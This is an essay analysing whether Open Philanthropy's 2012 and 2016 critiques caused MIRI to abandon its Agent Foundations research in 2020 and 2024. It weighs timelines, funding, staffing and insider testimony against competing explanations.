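But MIRI concentrated on the kind of theory Karnofsky expected to be useless or harmful. It also had its own reasons for the timing of this research. Muehlhauser had written that the institute needed at least a few million dollars a year, and enough interested mathematicians, before it could seriously begin to form a research team. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that by October 2013 MIRI was running research workshops, and Yudkowsky wanted to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

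### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky also moved towards MIRI's position. He already thought in 2012 that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause for philanthropy. In *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), he told the other two that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, a wider category than extinction risks.

By September 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind much further. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, he wrote that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously, thought better of the effective altruism community, and had changed his view of how much weight to give measurable results and "feedback loops" when judging an idea. The third change directly concerns the 2012 critique, where he faulted the institute for avoiding such feedback.

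Karnofsky gave his reasons in the longer accompanying essay. He had once assumed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying, and had thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of those reasons. He gave up this assumption as he got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard about a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico.

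Karnofsky's high opinion of MIRI's staff in that essay was also a reversal, because in 2012 he had seen nothing to suggest that they were well suited to understanding the main issues in AI. His conversations with MIRI probably influenced him somewhat, though much of what he described came from elsewhere. He still helped decide to limit MIRI's grant in the same year as the essay.

### Management and research

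The institute accepted criticism of its management much more readily than criticism of its research. One reason is that Muehlhauser was new, so admitting that the institute had kept poor accounts for years did not reflect badly on him and made his reforms look better. Accepting Karnofsky's view of the research would have required him to agree that the institute's central project was dangerous or pointless.

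Management failures are also easier to prove. The money was visibly gone, but no one in 2012 could show whether a theory of Friendly AI would matter decades later. MIRI responded similarly to the 2016 reviews, correcting the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* but defending its reasons for doing the work.

Muehlhauser explicitly agreed with Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's management, but he presented the reforms as work already in progress. The record is therefore much better evidence that he thought Karnofsky was right about management than that Karnofsky changed what the institute did. The institute just as explicitly rejected Karnofsky's criticism of its research, and its later choices were consistent with that rejection.

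The reforms also left some of the criticism unanswered. In 2016 Open Philanthropy still criticized MIRI's communication style and its distance from academia.

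## Did the criticism cause the retreat?

Open Philanthropy's reviewers doubted MIRI's mathematics in 2016, and MIRI no longer does that mathematics, so the two may be connected. However, MIRI gave up research in both 2020 and 2024, and the reviewers had read only the research it gave up in 2024. Their criticism could have affected the projects abandoned in 2020 only through a more general argument, such as the one about deep learning leading to powerful AI soon.

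### Five explanations

The explanation most favorable to the critics is that they persuaded MIRI. Soares conceded many of their points within weeks, and within about a year Agent Foundations was no longer MIRI's largest focus. If the critics' arguments caused the change, MIRI should have started changing soon after the reviews, cited reasons similar to the reviewers', and moved towards the research the reviewers preferred.

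Another possibility is that MIRI retreated because its own research disappointed it. Soares had hoped for a record of solved problems, and he described the 2017 projects as having "failed" when no outsider had seen them. If this explanation is right, each retreat should have followed poor results, and MIRI should have kept whatever was going well.

MIRI may instead have given up the research because it thought too little time was left to finish it. A theory that takes thirty years to develop is no use if the AI it is meant for arrives in ten. If this explanation is right, we would expect MIRI to have dropped slow research after surprising advances in AI, even research it still thought was good.

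A shortage of money or staff could also have forced MIRI to give up the research. MIRI was small enough that losing one funder or two researchers could end a line of work. If that was the cause, the retreat would probably have followed a lost grant or a departure, and MIRI would probably have wanted to resume the work once it had the means.

Finally, the criticism may have worked indirectly. It could have discouraged recruits or damaged MIRI's reputation. The critics' ideas could also have entered MIRI through conversations and new staff, without its leaders deciding that the critics were right. The 2016 machine learning agenda looks like an example of this. Indirect influence is the hardest explanation to test because it would leave only small traces, such as an applicant who mentions the reviews or a new employee who arrives with a critic's research plan.

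### When MIRI changed course

Soares published his replies to the reviews in September 2016, which gives a date to measure from.

| Change at MIRI | Date | Distance from September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced the machine learning agenda | May 2016 | 4 months before |
| Began planning new research directions | Early 2017 | About half a year after |
| Had cut back the machine learning agenda | July 2017 | 10 months after |
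| Declared the 2017 directions largely a failure | December 2020 | 4 years and 3 months after |
| Parted with the Agent Foundations team | June 2024 | 7 years and 9 months after |

The long gaps between the criticism and the two retreats are evidence against a direct effect. People can take years to accept an argument, but MIRI kept funding Agent Foundations throughout, even when it changed strategy in 2020, which would have been a convenient time to stop.

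The change in early 2017 is a better candidate for an effect of the criticism, because it came within months of the reviews and led to the work that replaced Agent Foundations as MIRI's largest focus. From the dates alone, it would be reasonable to suspect that the reviews caused it.

The machine learning agenda came too early to be a response to the funder's verdict. Soares said in the autumn of 2016 that it followed naturally from hiring researchers with their own views of the alignment problem. MIRI's aims were also already changing. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a commenter recalled that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from its old goal of an AI that would work out what humanity wants and bring it about, and towards one that would carry out a limited task. The new agenda was about systems of that kind.

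The advisers were in contact with MIRI before the funder reached its decision, and MIRI had thanked all four for their help with the new agenda. They therefore probably influenced the agenda, though as colleagues rather than through their reviews.

A change in working conditions may have affected when the 2020 retreat happened. That March, MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and many of its researchers lived and worked together there. They felt they were getting feedback faster, running experiments that bore more directly on the main uncertainties, and changing course more often as a result. MIRI said the biggest of these changes of course was the move away from the 2017 directions.

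### The reasons MIRI gave

MIRI's December 2020 announcement mentions Open Philanthropy only as a donor. Bourgon's January 2024 strategy post does not attribute the retreat to the reviews either.

Organisations do not always admit that a critic was right, so this silence is fairly weak evidence. It is stronger evidence for MIRI than for most organisations, because MIRI had publicly agreed with critics before. In 2012 Muehlhauser agreed with criticism of its management, and in 2016 Soares agreed with criticism of the gaps in a proof.

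MIRI's publications in the months after the reviews mostly explained why it disagreed. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* (2016) used the exchange with Open Philanthropy to describe how MIRI's approach differed from others in AI safety. It argued that alignment might be many times harder than building AI, in which case the world was putting its research effort in the wrong place. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a post on why MIRI and Christiano were pursuing different research, and to Taylor's account of the motivations for highly reliable agent design. MIRI would have had little reason to promote either if the reviewers had quietly persuaded it.

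MIRI's two programmes also look different when judged by its own standards. Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of the agenda's big open problems within five years. By the autumn of 2016 he thought logical induction was serious progress on two, perhaps three, of them. So just after the reviewers called the work unimpressive, he believed Agent Foundations was ahead of schedule. If the agenda later disappointed him, it must have been because of something that happened after that.

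According to a MIRI staff member, the organization's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, were discouraged in 2022 and felt that their past efforts had failed. The staff member said that MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly for the two men to think it would make the difference to human survival. The staff member added that neither man had checked this description. It agrees with what MIRI said in 2024, when it praised the Agent Foundations team's work but doubted that significant results would come soon enough.

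### Where MIRI went instead

The advisers mostly wanted research that stayed close to machine learning. MIRI had several chances to move in this direction but did not pursue any of them for long.

MIRI cut back its machine learning agenda within fourteen months of announcing it. Its most ambitious project from 2017 was meant to replace gradient descent, the basis of modern machine learning. When MIRI gave that project up, it wrote that its next directions were "not likely to resemble the directions that are popular outside of MIRI today". It turned to policy in 2023.

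This is the strongest evidence that the reviewers did not persuade MIRI, but they may still have persuaded it in part. They claimed both that Agent Foundations was unlikely to help and that other safety research was better. MIRI could have come to accept the first claim while still rejecting the second, which would have made policy a sensible choice. But MIRI did not talk as if it had accepted the first claim. In 2024 it still described the Agent Foundations team's subject as one of the most crucial problems facing humanity.

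Taylor, who had led the machine learning agenda, explained why it stalled. To show that a problem was solvable, the researchers would typically point to an existing method with a known flaw and add a vague intuition that something better was possible, perhaps because people manage it. For example, an AI system might pursue a reward signal, while people seem to care about the world itself. Taylor found that such problems did not lead to tractable research. In Agent Foundations, by contrast, a researcher could have strong grounds for thinking that a problem had a solution, such as the problem of how a reasoner can trust itself.

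MIRI had therefore tried something close to what the critics recommended, then dropped it. Its experience may be weak evidence about machine learning research in general, because the agenda was unusually ambitious. MIRI was trying to solve the whole alignment problem for very powerful systems, whereas a more typical project would have studied one fault in an existing system.

### Money and staff

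Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI grew, so the criticism does not seem to have caused the retreat by cutting off MIRI's funding. Ten months after receiving the largest of these grants, MIRI announced that its main research had failed.

In late 2020 MIRI had enough money but lacked a plan it believed in. By December it had received about $1 million less than it expected to spend that year, yet it skipped its fundraiser and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021.

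MIRI kept the Agent Foundations team for two and a half years after Open Philanthropy's last known general grant ran out, and it still had ample reserves when it let the team go. Open Philanthropy had also funded MIRI without requiring any change in the research, so MIRI could ignore the reviews without any obvious penalty.

Staff losses explain more about the machine learning agenda than about the 2017 projects, since two of the agenda's main researchers had left by the time MIRI cut it back. MIRI may not have had enough people for the 2017 projects to begin with. In its 2018 update, it appealed at length for software engineers. Buck Shlegeris, who split his time at MIRI between technical work and recruitment, expected it to hire about ten over the next year.

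In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* (2019), Shlegeris told a reader who asked about the hiring shortfall that MIRI had hired about five engineers. He had come to think MIRI needed to be pickier, because small differences in skill greatly affected output in such abstract work. MIRI also had little management, so each engineer had to understand the whole project well enough to decide what to do next. The shortage of engineers could have contributed to the slow pace that Soares complained of a year later, but Shlegeris did not blame the shortage on Open Philanthropy's criticism.

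### Two worries about time

The reviewers had the least hope for the agenda if deep learning produced transformative AI soon, and MIRI later said its research was moving too slowly for the time available. These sound like the same worry, but that doesn't show that MIRI got it from the reviewers.

MIRI's complaint was about speed, while the reviewers doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would be useful for understanding a large neural network. A finished theory in 2020 would therefore have resolved MIRI's complaint but not the reviewers'. Both worries depend on how soon powerful AI arrives, but only the reviewers' worry depends on what kind of AI it is.

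MIRI came closer to the reviewers' reasoning in early 2017, when it concluded that advanced AI was more likely to resemble existing systems. But it cited AlphaGo's victories, which everyone in the field had watched, and an internal reviewer had used AlphaGo as an example too. MIRI and the reviewer were probably responding separately to the same event, so the similarity is not good evidence that the reviews influenced MIRI.

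Some invented numbers show how little the match proves. Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that the reviews influenced MIRI's thinking about time. If they did, MIRI would very probably have gone on to say that AI was coming soon, so call that 90%. But MIRI might well have said so anyway, given what was happening in AI, so call that 80%. Then the match raises the belief to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 22%

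A more distinctive overlap would be much stronger evidence that the reviews influenced MIRI. For example, if MIRI had adopted the objection that guarantees about the limit do not help a system that must act soon, the reviewers would be a likely source.

The reviewers never saw the 2017 projects, but their general argument does apply to them. If deep learning was going to produce powerful AI within twenty years, a small institute had little chance of replacing deep learning's foundations first. MIRI started from nearly the same premise in 2017 and drew the opposite conclusion, that it should look for a replacement quickly. By 2020, nearly four years of trying had moved MIRI some way towards the critics' view of that attempt.

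Lack of time doesn't fully explain MIRI's decision to give up the research in 2024, because the halt to AI development that it was by then asking for would have given the theorists decades. The decision is partly explained by its leaders' wish to leave alignment to more intelligent people. They may also have lost some confidence in the research, which would bring them closer to the critics' view, whatever the cause.

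### What insiders could see

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor described her time as a MIRI researcher between 2015 and 2017. She wrote that she had said little about it in public until then, largely because she was afraid to. She later wrote that she had been a "dissident" in 2017, when she was trying to learn and share criticisms of MIRI and gather a splinter group. She believed that MIRI's private research after 2017 was worse than its earlier public work, but acknowledged that her disillusionment might have led her to exaggerate the decline.

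Taylor had co-written one of the reviewed papers, so she was well placed to see how the researchers took the reviews. Her account suggests that MIRI faced internal criticism in the year after the reviews, and that this did not change its course. Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but had misconstrued some of their conversations. He recalled regular misunderstandings between them before she left. They disagreed about what he had said about plans for using advanced AI, so their dispute does little to settle how MIRI took the reviews.

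The most direct testimony about persuasion comes from Shlegeris, a MIRI employee. He wrote in November 2019, before either retreat, that MIRI did not change its strategy much as a result of talking to deeply engaged people with very different views, such as Christiano, the adviser who knew its work best. He said that individual researchers, including himself, often did change their minds after such conversations. But he started recruiting for MIRI only in late 2017, so he was describing a general pattern and not what its leaders thought of the 2016 reviews.

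His other answers show how a critic's influence might have spread from person to person. He said that one of the two main gambles of his career was working on MIRI's approach instead of someone else's, and admitted that he was sometimes unsure whether the approach was good. He also said he would be persuaded that AI safety needed no more work if Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and Amodei agreed that the problem was solved. Two of those four had advised Open Philanthropy on the 2016 review.

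When Evan Hubinger joined MIRI, he planned to continue research proposed by Christiano, one of the critics. He had just finished an internship with Christiano and others at OpenAI. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, he wrote that MIRI was the easiest place for him to continue his work and that his beliefs about AI safety had not substantively changed. He would keep working on "amplification", Christiano's proposal to train AI systems on answers that a person reaches with help from other AI systems. His part was to make sure that a system trained this way would pursue the objective its designers had set.

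In 2020, while working at MIRI, Hubinger compared eleven proposals for making advanced machine learning systems safe and designed two new versions of "debate", in which AI systems argue and a person judges. So MIRI was employing someone who did the kind of work its critics favoured. But its leaders wrote in the same update that they remained pessimistic about most such proposals, which suggests that Hubinger's presence had not changed their minds.

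There is little sign that the reviews drove recruits away. Shlegeris described four talented people who had turned down important technical work on AI risk or similar dangers. One had a comfortable job, another was in the middle of a PhD, a third thought powerful AI was probably far off, and the fourth was unsure about the effective altruism community's more unusual beliefs. None of them seems to have mentioned the funder's criticism. But these are a recruiter's anecdotes, and he would not have met anyone who read the reviews and never got in touch.

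| Witness | Position | Could know at first hand | Could not know at first hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Executive director during the review and in 2020 | Why the leaders changed course | How often outsiders avoided MIRI because of the reviews |
| Taylor | Researcher, 2015 to 2017 | How researchers took the reviews; why the machine learning agenda stalled | Why MIRI retreated in 2020 and 2024 |
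| Shlegeris | Recruiter from late 2017, also a researcher by 2019 | Hiring; the 2017 projects; how staff responded to critics by 2019 | The leaders' first reaction to the reviews |
| Hubinger | Researcher who joined after working with Christiano | Whether MIRI tolerated a critic's approach | The leaders' first reaction to the reviews |

Soares knew more about the decisions than the others did, but he also had more reason to present them as MIRI's own.

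### Did MIRI listen to its critics?

Whether MIRI could have learned from the reviews depends partly on how it treated critics in general. Shlegeris conceded that MIRI engaged with critics less than it could have, and that this probably made it more likely that MIRI was "barking completely up the wrong tree". He thought the risk was worth taking because alignment researchers, unlike physicists, had not had a long time to learn which kinds of argument go wrong. In his view, it could be better for people with different intuitions to work apart until some of them had results that would convince the rest.

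He supported this with a post by Karnofsky, who had spent almost a decade publishing his organisation's reasoning in detail. Karnofsky could hardly think of a time when an unexpected commenter had changed his views by raising an important new point. Most of the useful criticism came from a few well-informed people who followed the work closely.

That is a good reason not to worry much about casual critics, but it hardly justifies neglecting someone like Christiano, the sort of critic Karnofsky found useful. Yet Shlegeris partly agreed with MIRI that talking to people who disagreed with its leaders as much as Christiano did was not clearly worth their time. He was more troubled that MIRI's secrecy kept such people from helping, since Christiano had made significant contributions to its research.

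One commenter thought this picture too gloomy. The commenter estimated that MIRI's leaders and Christiano had spent more than 25 hours, and perhaps more than 100, arguing over their research plans in person and in writing. On many points, each side could state the other's case well enough to pass for a supporter. The commenter suspected that rivals in other small fields usually make less effort. If the estimate is right, MIRI did listen to its best-informed critic. A few written reviews are then less likely to have persuaded MIRI, since so many hours of argument had not.

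#### An argument about a bomb

A long exchange about MIRI's decision theory in the same question session shows how people can engage seriously without either side changing its mind. Many academic philosophers reject the theory. Suppose a predictor who is wrong only once in a trillion times has put a million dollars in a glass box if it predicted that you would open the box, and a bomb if it predicted that you would not. You see the bomb. You can leave unharmed, or open the box and die.

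A sceptic of MIRI's theory thought that opening the box was plainly irrational, because you would knowingly choose a terrible outcome. Defenders of the theory compare how different kinds of people fare. Someone who would open the box whatever it held finds the million dollars in all but one case in a trillion, while someone who would walk away from a bomb nearly always finds one and leaves with nothing. Under the theory, it is therefore better to be the first kind of person, even in the rare case where that is fatal.

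The sceptic agreed that it could be rational to take a pill in advance that would turn you into that kind of person, but denied that this made the later act rational. After many long messages, the two sides worked out that philosophers mostly ask what makes an act rational, while people in AI safety more often ask how a decision-maker should work. His opponent thanked him for making his position clearer but did not accept that these were really separate questions, and neither of them gave up their view.

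#### The public debates of 2021

The best evidence against the charge that MIRI avoided its critics is the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a published series in which Yudkowsky and Soares debated people who disagreed with them, including Christiano, Ngo and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. These five offered to answer readers' questions at the end, and the closing discussion drew almost 200 comments.

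These debates came after the 2020 retreat, so they could have contributed only to the later one. MIRI wrote in 2024 that the debates had helped it communicate its perspective, but did not say they had changed its plans.

Critics were still complaining when MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team was leaving. One LessWrong reader guessed that Matthew Barnett, a persistent sceptic of MIRI's arguments, had put perhaps a hundred times as much effort into answering MIRI as MIRI had put into answering him in public. Another reader replied that MIRI had perhaps published more debates with its critics than almost any other organisation in the field, and thought it should now spend its time on policymakers. Both readers could be right, because MIRI argued at great length with a few people it knew well and rarely with anyone else.

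The 2016 reviewers were divided in the same way. The advisers had MIRI's attention before, during and after the review. The external reviewers were anonymous, so MIRI could answer their written comments but could not easily build on them through the kind of further conversation Soares had wanted.

### How likely each explanation is

Lack of time best explains both retreats, though disappointing results were at least as important in 2020. The judgements below are about what caused each retreat, not whether the critics were right.

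| Explanation | Retreat of 2020 | Retreat of 2024 | Evidence that would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewers persuaded MIRI | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Emails or notes from MIRI's leaders in late 2016 and early 2017 that rely on the reviewers' arguments |
| The research failed by MIRI's own standards | Very likely a main cause | Probably a partial cause | The unpublished results of the 2017 projects; MIRI's internal assessments of Agent Foundations after 2020 |
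| Too little time was left | Very likely a main cause | Very likely the main cause | Records showing that the leaders had lost faith in the research for other reasons |
| Money or staff losses forced the change | Unlikely, though slow hiring may have contributed | Very unlikely | Internal budgets; any correspondence with Open Philanthropy about a grant after 2020 |
| The criticism worked indirectly | Possible, but probably a small effect | Possible, but probably a small effect | Interviews with people who considered joining MIRI, and with staff who changed their minds after talking to the advisers |

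The criticism is slightly more likely to have persuaded MIRI in the 2024 retreat than in the other one, because the reviewers had at least read the research involved and MIRI's leaders did end up with too little hope in it. The criticism is much more likely to have led indirectly to the machine learning agenda than to either retreat.

The most useful new evidence would probably concern early 2017, when MIRI was choosing its new directions and the reviews were a few months old. Soares and Yudkowsky could say whether anyone brought up the reviews then. Demski would be a good person to ask about 2024, because he took part in the discussions about his team's future.
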